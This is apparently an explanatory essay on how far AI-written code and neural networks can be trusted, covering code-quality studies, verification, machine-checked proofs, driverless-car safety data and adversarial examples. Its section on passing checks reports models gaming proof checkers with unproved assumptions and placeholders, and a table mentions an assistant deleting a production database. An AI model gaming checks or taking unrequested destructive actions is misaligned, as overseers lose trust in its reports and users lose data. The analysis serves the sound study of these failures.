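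The company did not reject or later undo much more code, which suggests that AI-written code was not much worse. The share of pull requests it merged fell from 91% to 85%, but it merged AI-written changes as often as others once the researchers adjusted for author, month and size. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

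This is good evidence against a collapse in quality, but the code could still contain many faults. The merge rate depends on how strictly people review changes, and the share of changes reviewed by at least one person had fallen from 89% to 68%. People undo a faulty change only if they notice the fault and trace it to that change. A security hole like the one in the Django task could stay in the code for years without affecting either figure. The study by He and colleagues had no data on outages, and they say that their measures miss defects and code that is hard to maintain.

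A steady fault rate also means more faults as the volume of code grows. He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026 a typical developer was making 1.8 times as many pull requests, and 1.4 times as many that undid earlier work. Bug fixes had grown faster than the total, to 2.6 times their earlier number. Some of these may have repaired old faults that nobody had had time to fix, and others new faults in AI-written code, but they could not tell which.

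Other field research has found mixed results. He et al. cite studies in which code written by agents needed more rewriting later, and others in which AI tools sped up development but lowered quality. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers who took over code written with AI help found it no harder to work with than code written without it.

### Is there a fair comparison with people?

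Human programmers also write bugs, so a fault rate for AI-written code means little without a rate for human code to compare it with. Trail of Bits states that models are not even close to making fewer errors than people, but offers no measurement.

The results above don't provide a fair comparison with human programmers. METR's maintainers compared the models' first attempts with human patches that had already been reviewed. In SusVibes, human programmers would score zero on security, because the researchers chose only features that a person had once written insecurely. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, describes an older experiment with the same bias. Researchers gave GitHub Copilot the situations in which people had introduced security holes in C and C++ programs. It repeated the human mistake more often than it wrote the corrected version, but not every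 time.

*Decalage* (2026) cites two experiments, with different results, that compared people who had an AI assistant with people who didn't. In one, participants with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident in it. In the other, 58 students wrote programs in C, and those with an assistant produced at most 10% more critical security bugs. Both experiments used much older models, and neither measured what an agent does alone.

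The largest direct comparison of human and AI code is *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026). It uses 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from public projects. For each function, an AI model wrote a version from the short description the human author had left in the code. Automatic analysis tools then searched both versions for suspicious patterns.

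The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones. In Python and Java they triggered more security warnings, and more serious ones. In C the reverse was true, and the human functions triggered more of the serious warnings about memory. The researchers later tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks from a set they had selected because it was prone to problems. The tools found defects in about two thirds of its solutions and security problems in about a third.

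These tools report patterns that often go with faults, and about half of the security warnings in Kabanov's study were false alarms. The human and AI authors also had different tasks. The human functions had often grown over years as their projects changed, while the model was given only a sentence or two describing the function. A shorter AI-written function may be simpler, or it may leave out cases that the human author had learned to handle.

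A fair comparison would require giving current agents and professional programmers the same tasks, the same knowledge of the project and the same chance to revise, then counting the faults that appeared in their code over months of use. Nobody seems to have published such a study, so claims that AI systems generally write better or worse code than people go beyond the evidence.

### Which faults resemble human ones?

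The Trail of Bits essay describes a case in which Claude misdiagnosed a crash and wrote a faulty fix. A developer was using Vendetect, a tool that finds copied code, when it crashed. Claude blamed a function that calls itself repeatedly, which can exhaust a program's memory in Python. It rewrote the function and submitted the change with a long, confident explanation. The crash stopped, but the new function was wrong, and the tool no longer produced results. The old function had been safe because it never called itself more than a few times. The actual cause was a pair of files in the developer's project whose names differed only in capitalization, which a Mac normally treats as the same name.

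Claude had misread the problem and changed code that needed no change. Most of the faults described so far fall into four groups, although no study has measured how common each group is.

| Kind of fault | Example | Do people make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reading of the request | Claude takes a clash of filenames for a bug in Vendetect | Yes, especially people new to a project |
| Missed edge case | A translated counter never returns to 0 | Yes, often |
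| Insecure default | The password check answers too quickly for some accounts | Yes, since a person had first made the mistake in every SusVibes task |
| Unrequested change | Replit's assistant deletes a production database | Sometimes, but large rewrites cost a person much more effort |

Chacón Sartori (2025) argues in the philosophical essay *Architectures of Error* that faults in AI-written code resemble human ones only superficially, because their causes differ. People make mistakes because they are tired, hurried, overconfident or unaware of a threat, and a few write harmful code on purpose. A model repeats insecure patterns that were common in its training text and is poorly prepared for kinds of attack that were rare there.

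He also argues that a model cannot recognise its own failures unless a person has defined what counts as failure. That is too strong for current agents, which find and repair many of their own bugs. But the agents in the C compiler project did rely on tests that Carlini had chosen or written.

A model that has learned an insecure pattern will tend to repeat it whenever a similar request comes up, whereas a tired programmer's slips vary from day to day and from person to person. Models from different companies can also share the same gap, as the three identical translations of the C function suggest. If thousands of programmers ask for the same feature, many may receive the same fault, and an attacker who finds it in one program will know what to look for in the others.

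## Can checking make an unreliable generator trustworthy?

Dividing 8,633 by each prime number in order finds its two prime factors, 89 and 97, on the 24th division. Checking them takes one multiplication. A model that guessed such factors and was wrong 99 times in 100 would still be useful, because a short program could check each guess and keep only the correct ones.

Checks on code are rarely this exact. A test suite, a reviewer or a second model will accept some wrong outputs and reject some right ones. Let g be the chance that an output is right, a the chance that the checker accepts a right output, and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A share ga of all outputs is then right and accepted, and a share (1 − g)b is wrong and accepted. The chance that an accepted output is wrong is therefore

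P(wrong | accepted) = (1 − g)b / [(1 − g)b + ga]

Suppose the checker accepts 95% of right outputs and 5% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 60% of the time, 570 right and 20 wrong outputs out of 1,000 pass, so about 3% of the accepted outputs are wrong. If the generator is right only 5% of the time, 95 right and 95 wrong outputs out of 2,000 pass, so half of the accepted outputs are wrong.

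| Generator is right | b = 5% | b = 1% | b = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 0.3% | 0.06% | 0.006% |
| 60% of the time | 3% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 5% of the time | 50% | 17% | 2% |

The table gives the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, with *a* fixed at 95%. This share matters most for agents that keep trying until their work passes. On easy tasks, nearly everything that passes is right, but on tasks the agent rarely gets right, the same checker can accept as many wrong answers as right ones. A checker's good record on routine work is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on hard tasks.

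Adding a second checker of the same quality reduces the 3% to about 0.2% if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If it accepts exactly the same wrong outputs as the first, the figure stays at 3%.

### What tests miss

Even a sound test shows only that a program works on the inputs it tests. If a program fails on a share p of inputs, it passes n randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If it passes 200 such tests, we can be fairly confident that it fails on less than 1.5% of inputs drawn the same way. Showing this way that a flight controller fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of flight without a failure.

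A program can pass 200 random tests and still fail on nearly 1% of inputs. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write their own version of a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the other 21 failed between 2 and 9,656 times. A program that failed as often as the worst one would pass 200 such tests about one time in seven.

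People who write tests also tend to think of ordinary inputs, whereas a program can generate millions of strange ones. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built a tool called Csmith that writes random but valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. They didn't need to know the right output in advance, because a compiler that disagreed with the rest was probably at fault.

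Researchers using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested, including some that companies use for safety-critical equipment, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so it returned true. These compilers already had large test suites, but Csmith combined language features in ways the suites did not.

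The comparison needs several programs that do the same job. Compilers meet this condition, so Carlini's agents could compare theirs with GCC, but most new software has no equivalent.

### How much code can people read?

A human reviewer can ask whether the program is what somebody wanted, which no test suite can do. But reading code takes time, and models have made writing it much faster. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of changes as output doubled. If the study's figures for output and review cover the same period, the number of changes that people reviewed rose from about 19 to 30 a month per developer, while the number that nobody reviewed rose from about two to 14.

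An unread change passes this check whether it is right or wrong. Suppose that 60% of changes are right and that a careful reader accepts 95% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. If people read 89% of changes, as they did at the company before its output doubled, about 10% of the accepted changes are wrong. If they read 68%, as they did afterwards, about 20% are wrong, even though they read just as carefully. The company's real error rates are unknown, and the unread changes may have been mostly trivial ones that tests covered well. Still, a team that doubles its output without adding reviewers weakens its checking, even if its rules stay the same.

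### Do separate authors make the same mistakes?

A second model can read every change at low cost and at any hour, as the AI reviewers did for Bun. But it may miss the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the change.

Knight and Leveson designed their experiment to measure how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Engineers had proposed making software safer by having separate teams write versions of a program and taking the majority's answer. The calculated gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently. Airbus already used two separately written programs in the system that moves the A310's slats and flaps, with a disconnection if their outputs differed.

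The 27 programs did not fail independently. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would be expected to fail on the same input in about 127 of the million tests if the failures were unrelated, but this happened in 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. The common faults appeared in programs from both universities, although the programmers at the two had never worked together.

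Some of these faults came from the same wrong idea. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This works in exact mathematics, but the cosine barely changes for angles near zero, so 0° and 0.5° have the same cosine to four decimal places. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a line, handled only one of the two possible arrangements. The specification was clear in both cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places, or that testing removes the mistakes unique to one program and leaves the shared ones.

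Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on an average of about 700 inputs in a million. A rough calculation from the published counts, covering every possible group of three programs, puts the average for a group at about 37, with a vote counted as lost whenever two of the three fail. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 19, but would have cut it by a factor of over 600 if the programs had failed independently. Voting between repeated runs of one model has the same problem, because their failures are not independent either.

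In the Csmith study, Yang and colleagues knew of the earlier result and looked for shared failures, but never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They thought this was because most of the bugs were in the stages that transform a compiler's internal representation of the program, which differs greatly between compilers. How much two authors' mistakes overlap therefore has to be measured for each kind of work.

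Language models have revived interest in the older idea, because getting ten versions of a program no longer means paying ten programmers. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it. There is reason to expect models to resemble the students more than the compilers, since different models learn from much of the same public text. The three identical translations in the Trail of Bits essay also came from different companies' models.

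A second model is less useful as a reviewer if it shares even a small part of the generator's errors. Suppose the generator is right 60% of the time, and a tenth of its errors come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, so the reviewer always accepts them. If it also accepts 5% of the other errors and 95% of the right outputs, about 9% of what it accepts is wrong, compared with 3% if it didn't share the misunderstanding. Adding more reviewers with the same misunderstanding could never bring the figure below about 6%, even if they caught every other error. A test or a proof helps because it can fail for different reasons than a model does.

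### What does a proof establish?

Formal verification replaces samples of behaviour with a mathematical argument about all inputs. A function that returns the largest number in a list is small enough to show how. Its specification has two parts. The list must contain at least one number, and the result r must satisfy two conditions:

r is in the list, and x ≤ r for every x in the list

The program sets r to the first number, then goes through the rest, replacing r whenever it meets a larger one. The proof that this works uses a statement that stays true throughout: r is one of the numbers seen so far, and none of them is larger. This is true after the first number. If it is true after one step, it is true after the next, because the program replaces r if the new number is larger and keeps r otherwise. Once the program has seen the whole list, the statement is the same as the specification.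 The proof covers lists of every length, including those nobody would ever test.

A computer can check such arguments. In Dafny, a programming language made for this purpose, the author writes the specification and the statement about r next to the code, and an automatic solver works out whether everything follows. Verus does something similar for Rust programs. In Lean, the author usually supplies more of the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each step.

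The Csmith study gave an unusually hard test to CompCert, a C compiler whose developers have proved most of it correct. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code, all in its front end, which the proof did not cover. They also found a fault in the specification behind the proof. Its formal description of the processor left out the limit on a 16-bit field, which cannot hold anything below −32,768, so CompCert sometimes put −44,432 into one. The next tool in the chain caught this error.

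Testing found no bugs in the middle part of CompCert, where all the other compilers had them. CompCert's developers responded to the bugs found elsewhere by extending the proof to more of the front end, and about six processor-years of testing on the new version found no case where it produced wrong code. This is strong evidence that proofs prevent real faults and that faults concentrate in the parts a proof doesn't cover.

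### Can models write the proofs?

Few programs have such proofs, because writing a proof has usually taken far more work than writing the program. A model could change this, since a proof checker rejects invalid proofs however unreliable their author is. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses "vericoding" to mean writing both a program and its proof from a formal specification. The study gave nine models more than 2,000 tasks in each of three languages. A model usually had five attempts at a task and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

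| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

People usually quote the figures in the last column, but someone who uses a single model should expect those in the middle. Dafny is easier partly because its solver does much of the proving and its whole numbers have no maximum size, whereas a Verus proof must also show that no number grows too large for the machine. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the Lean material the models were trained on was mostly mathematics. The tasks typically needed fewer than 100 lines.

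*AlgoVeri* (2026) tested newer models on classical algorithms, with matching specifications in all three languages. GPT-5.3 Codex solved 42.9% in Dafny but only 11.7% in Verus and in Lean. The lower scores compared with the best in the earlier study do not show that models got worse, because these tasks are harder.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tests agents on whole collections of connected code rather than single functions. Agents were given 43 Lean projects based on real software, with an average of 63 specifications each, and had 90 minutes to write the code and prove that it met every specification. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight, although it was often still writing proofs when time ran out.

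GPT-5.5 satisfied 87.3% of the individual specifications. If its failures had been random, it would have completed a project of 63 specifications about once in 5,000 attempts, so the failures must have been concentrated in certain projects. Ye and colleagues found that the unproved specifications often depended on the same few missing facts about how the parts of a project fit together. The successful runs had built up shared libraries of such facts. The study predates GPT-6 Astra, whose record on the Erdős problems suggests it might do considerably better.

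### What the specification leaves out

When a proof checker accepts a program, b is close to zero for one kind of error, a program that breaks its specification. The specification itself may still be wrong. For example, the specification for a program that finds the largest number in a list might require only that the result be at least zero. A program that always returns 0 would meet that specification. Given the list 5, 3, 7, it would return 0 instead of 7, even though the proof would be valid.

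In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) use this example and measure how often similar cases occur. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they recreated an earlier system that writes Python programs by way of Dafny. On a set of simple programming problems, Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But only 5.3% of those contained any statement about what the result should be, and only 1.9% referred to a separately defined specification. For the others, the verifier had shown, for example, that the program would finish, but not that its answer was right.

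Code can therefore be accurately described as "99% verified" even when almost nothing useful has been proved about it. The other programs were not necessarily wrong, and the earlier system had never claimed to prove more. The researchers' own system required every accepted program to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11% to 15% of the accepted programs failed hidden tests, most likely because a model had written the specifications and some did not express the problem correctly.

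People also write weak specifications. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that had changed in translation from another language. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. This method can expose requirements that contradict each other, but not a consistent requirement that differs from what the user wanted.

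Some requirements are missing from a specification because nobody thought to state them. *AxDafny* (2026) reports that a system proved its programs correct for 52 of 100 programming-contest problems of medium difficulty. After conversion to Python, only six of the 52 passed the contest's own tests. Two used too much memory and 44 were too slow. Conversion may have slowed them down, but the specifications did not cover speed, so the proofs could not rule out slow programs. In *Vero*, too, agents sometimes replaced an efficient algorithm with a slower one that was easier to prove correct.

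The password check that revealed usernames through its timing is a more dangerous case. Proving that the function returns the right answer would not have exposed the fault. To rule it out, someone would have had to specify how long the function should take, and a person who thought of that would probably have avoided the fault anyway. Proof is therefore most useful when a requirement is easy to state but hard to meet.

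### Passing the check without doing the task

In the formula, b is a fixed property of the checker, but in practice it also depends on which wrong outputs the checker receives. Training that rewards code for passing automatic checks favours any code that passes, even if it is wrong, so errors that the checker catches become rarer and errors that it misses become more common.

Suppose, as before, that a model is right 60% of the time and the checker accepts 95% of its right outputs and 5% of its wrong ones. The model's pass rate is 59%. If training teaches the model to get half of its wrong outputs past the checker, without changing how many outputs are right, the pass rate rises to 77%. Its developers would see an 18-point improvement, but the share of accepted outputs that are wrong would rise from 3% to 26%.

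Proof checkers have this problem too. A Dafny program can assume a statement without proof, and anything can be proved from a false assumption. Lean has a similar placeholder for missing proofs. After seeing models try such devices, Bursuc and colleagues wrote a separate program to reject solutions that used them. *AlgoVeri* found that Gemini 3 Flash's success rate in Dafny fell by about 15 percentage points when the researchers also excluded solutions that passed the verifier but ignored the instructions.

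Ye and colleagues took more precautions. They copied only the permitted parts of an agent's work into a fresh project, rejected any proof that relied on assumptions the agent had added, and looked for tricks that made the code that ran differ from the code in the proof. For 14% of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to satisfy, they had rejected its work as cheating. A model can cheat in these ways without intending to deceive. Even so, a checker built to catch honest mistakes may need strengthening before anyone trains a model against it.

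### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics should be the best case for checking. A theorem's statement is often short even when its proof is enormous, so people can inspect the statement closely and have a computer check the proof. Two events in the autumn of 2026 tested this.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

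OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and affected two related ones. The company also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. It is far too early to conclude from three withdrawals out of 722 that the error rate is excellent, because hardly anyone could have read the manuscripts in a day. For the main results without a Lean proof, reliability depends on how strictly OpenAI selected them and how many specialists have time to read them. This is the same problem as with the software company's unread code, except that far fewer people are qualified to read the manuscripts.

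The second event was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function (every input for which its value is zero) is either a negative even integer or a complex number with real part 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the other numbers. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean that he had developed with Claude.

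A person reading one line of the proof every second, day and night, would need more than six months to finish it. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its main mathematical library, certified it in a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how. Several independent programs checked the proof, in case one had a bug, and two of them have been proved incapable of accepting an incorrect proof. The programs worked on an exported copy that could not run code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with the result.

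The specification also had to be checked. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matched the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's library. That statement is short, and it did not come from Alpöge. The proof had a separate safeguard against each of the weaknesses found in verified software, including a vague specification, a hidden assumption and a faulty checker. Although Claude can make mistakes and nobody has read most of the proof, it would be hard to name AI-generated work with stronger evidence that it is correct.

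The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved a broader version for a family of similar functions. In December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had still not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for the problem. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years (IBTimes Australia, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*).

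James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was excited by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and pointed out that no human yet fully understands it. Mathematicians usually want a proof to contain ideas they can use on other problems, and a certificate of correctness doesn't provide those. Alpöge says he hopes to simplify the argument and explain it himself.

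## When can a network be trusted to do the task itself?

Once someone has checked a program that a model wrote, people can run it unchanged for years without the model. But when a network does the task itself, every new input is another chance for a mistake that no earlier check covered.

Suppose a tax office calculates a million bills a year. If it asks a language model to write the tax program, the program may contain a fault, such as overcharging everyone who retired mid-year. When a pensioner complains, a programmer can find the faulty rule and correct every bill it affected. If a network calculates each bill directly and is right 99.99% of the time, about 100 bills a year will be wrong. They may have nothing obvious in common, so finding one may not help find the others.

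A network's developers can freeze its weights and remove any randomness, so that it always gives the same answer to the same input. But nobody can read the weights to find out which inputs the network gets wrong, whereas a programmer can read a tax rule to find its errors.

The tax office should therefore ask for the program. That isn't an option for a car that has to recognise a child behind a parked van, because nobody has managed to write ordinary rules that do this well.

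### Karpathy's case for learned programs

Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI development at Tesla, argued in *Software 2.0* (2017) that neural networks were a new way of writing software. The people who collect the training examples and choose the network's general structure are in effect its programmers. If the network fails on a rare case, they add more labelled examples of that case instead of editing code.

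Karpathy pointed to image recognition, speech and translation, where networks had replaced or were replacing elaborate hand-written systems. He also noted that a typical network performs the same number of operations on every input, so its running time and memory use are predictable and it almost never gets stuck in an endless loop. Large conventional programs rarely offer such guarantees. But these guarantees cover only time and memory, so a network can still give a wrong answer.

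He expected learned software to spread wherever people could easily test results many times but the algorithm was hard to design. He acknowledged that developers would often have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understood and a 99% accurate one they didn't. He also warned that networks can "silently fail", for example by adopting biases from their training data. Which model is better depends on the consequences of each one's errors and whether anything else would catch them.

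In a 2025 talk, Karpathy added a third kind of software, in which people program a language model in plain English (summarised in Trencseni, 2025, *Karpathy*). He had originally expected networks to replace much hand-written code, but networks used as coding agents now also write a great deal of conventional code. If an agent can produce a program and its tests in an afternoon, fewer tasks need a network to do them directly.

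### Are human drivers 99.99999999% reliable?

In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Alyssa Vance (2022) asked why self-driving cars had progressed so slowly while image and language models improved so quickly. Her main answer was that benchmarks measure average-case performance (how well a system does on typical inputs), but driving depends on worst-case performance (how badly it can do on any input it might receive).

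She estimated how reliably people drive. American roads have about one death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, one decision in 10¹⁰ is fatal, which is a reliability of 99.99999999%. Her post gives one nine too many. She compared this with text-generating models at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which had reached about 99.997%. Their failure rate, three in 100,000, is 300,000 times the drivers' rate.

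However, Vance's figure measures how well drivers, cars and roads together prevent deaths, whereas the figure for Redwood's models counts failures of the model's output. A commenter, ArthurB, replied that drivers can easily correct most wrong decisions with another decision. If a driver gets one decision in 1,000 wrong, and one mistake in ten million kills someone, there is still only one death per 10¹⁰ decisions, although the driver's accuracy is only 99.9%.

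Another commenter recalled reading that pilots make about one error every six minutes but have time to notice and correct it. If that is right, and the average flight lasts two hours, pilots would make about 800 million errors a year on the 40 million commercial flights in Vance's post, yet only a handful of those flights end in a fatal crash.

Other replies gave some of the credit to the surroundings. Engineers have spent a century designing roads and vehicles to make crashes rarer and less deadly. Institutions add safeguards so that one person's mistake doesn't become a disaster, and jobs have evolved around the mistakes people tend to make. These protections may not work as well for a machine that makes different mistakes. For example, a rumble strip that wakes a drowsy driver doesn't help a network that has misread the lane markings.

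Ivan Vendrov pointed out that people also slow down when they see something they don't understand. He thought a network that reads handwritten digits could become extremely reliable if it declined to answer on the most confusing 0.2%. He suggested adjusting its confidence scores to match its accuracy and having it decline whenever its score was below 90%. That threshold is far too low for the reliability he had in mind, since an answer with 90% confidence is wrong one time in ten. The adjustment also relies on familiar examples, so it may fail on an image unlike any of them.

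Developers therefore can't tell from Vance's exact figure how accurate a driving network has to be. Her distinction still matters, because a network that performs very well on average can have a few very dangerous weaknesses. She was sure that AI would eventually match human drivers, and driverless taxis have since driven enough miles to test this.

### What the record of driverless taxis shows

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, published its latest figures in September 2026. They cover 270 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The company estimates that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,026.

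Other analyses also favour the cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises peer-reviewed research by Kusano and colleagues, which found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives other figures from it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims, which does not rely on police reports. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

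| Analysis | Driverless miles | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own figures | 270 million | 82% for injury crashes, 95% for crashes with serious injury or death |
| Kusano and colleagues, reported by eWeek | 56.7 million | 85% for suspected serious injuries, 96% for intersection crashes |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% for property damage, 92% for bodily injury |
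| IIHS | About 50 million | 68% for crashes a person would typically report, 81% for injury crashes |

It is difficult to compare driverless cars fairly with human drivers because people leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, while driverless car companies had to report even minor scrapes until 2025. The IIHS researchers therefore had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They examined 736 crashes, some of which involved other companies' cars or a supervising driver on board, and kept only 22%.

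Only 64 of the crashes kept for the analysis involved driverless Waymo cars. With so few, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%, even if every judgement was right. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Still, the studies use different data and all find large reductions, which is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in the places where they operate. They aren't evidence about driverless cars in general, because other companies don't have to publish their mileage and mostly don't. They also measure the whole operation rather than a neural network on its own. As Vance noted, self-driving systems combine several models within a larger framework, and Waymo also decides where its cars may drive.

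The average also does not capture the risk of many cars failing at once. A drunk driver endangers the people near one car, but a software fault can affect every car that runs it. If an update made Waymo's cars misread a new kind of road sign, many of them could make the same mistake on the same day, and no one could have foreseen it from the earlier record.

Commenters on Vance's post disagreed about which human drivers driverless cars should be compared with. ArthurB thought the cars should match a rested and attentive driver, not an average that includes drunk drivers. Douglas_Knight replied that the average matters if robots replace everyone, but if they replace taxis, the comparison should be with taxi drivers, who are probably sober. Douglas_Knight's view seems better for predicting how many people will be hurt. But a passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and a careful friend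 has good reason to use ArthurB's stricter standard.

### How much can testing prove?

The 3/n rule for testing programs also applies to networks. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a billion hours would require a fleet of 1,000 aircraft to fly day and night for more than 340 years without a failure.

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could measure the reliability of ordinary software at that level. Running several versions of a program didn't solve the problem, because engineers would have to show that the versions failed independently, which would take just as much testing.

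If a fault appears after a billion hours and programmers correct it, the earlier hours are evidence of the corrected program's reliability only if the correction introduced no new fault. This is a greater problem for a network, because retraining can change its behaviour on inputs unrelated to the fault.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were at least that safe, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

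Waymo has driven 270 million miles, almost exactly this distance. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over those miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 5% chance of causing none, so even a record with no deaths would only just meet the standard. The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had over a thousand injury crashes. Waymo reports a 95% reduction in serious injuries and deaths combined, which doesn't establish an equal reduction in deaths alone.

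Aviation's requirement is stricter still. At 25 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death every 3.7 million hours. The limit for each kind of catastrophic aircraft failure is about 270 times lower than that rate.

Simulation can supply more miles, including dangerous situations that are rare on real roads. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated test runs of the motion planner in Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The simulated car crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver, even though the planner had perfect information about the traffic around it. A result this bad is useful even if the simulator is far from perfect. But to show that a system fails only once in a billion hours, engineers would need to know that the simulator reproduces events at least that rare, and they have little data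 to check this.

### Inputs designed to make a network fail

Testing on typical inputs also misses mistakes that someone causes on purpose. In an adversarial example, an attacker changes an input slightly, often too slightly for people to notice, and the network's answer changes completely. *Software 2.0* mentions such attacks among the strange properties of learned software. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). Their network identified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after they added a faint pattern.

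A very simple network shows how this can happen. Suppose it multiplies each of an image's n values by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker moves every value by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score, the total increase is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each value moves by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 15. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so they typically move the score by only 0.04. The network could therefore pass millions of tests with random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the changes. Real networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that they behave enough like this one for the explanation to apply.

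The main defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training lowers the average error on the examples as they are. Adversarial training first looks for the small change to each example that increases the error most, and then adjusts the weights to handle it:

minimise over w the average of max loss(f_w(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), with every value of δ between −ε and ε

Adversarial training prepares a network for the worst case, but only for changes of the kind and size that the developers chose. It is also much slower than ordinary training, and it usually makes the network less accurate on unaltered images.

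Many other defences have looked better than they were. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine new defences and found that seven merely made it harder for the usual attacks to work out how to change the input. With modified attacks, they defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports similar results for 12 defences for language models. Attacks got past most of them in more than 90% of attempts, though attacks had almost never succeeded in most of the developers' own tests.

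Progress on making image classifiers resist attacks has been slow. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% accuracy under a standard set of attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. Good networks get well over 95% of the unaltered pictures right.

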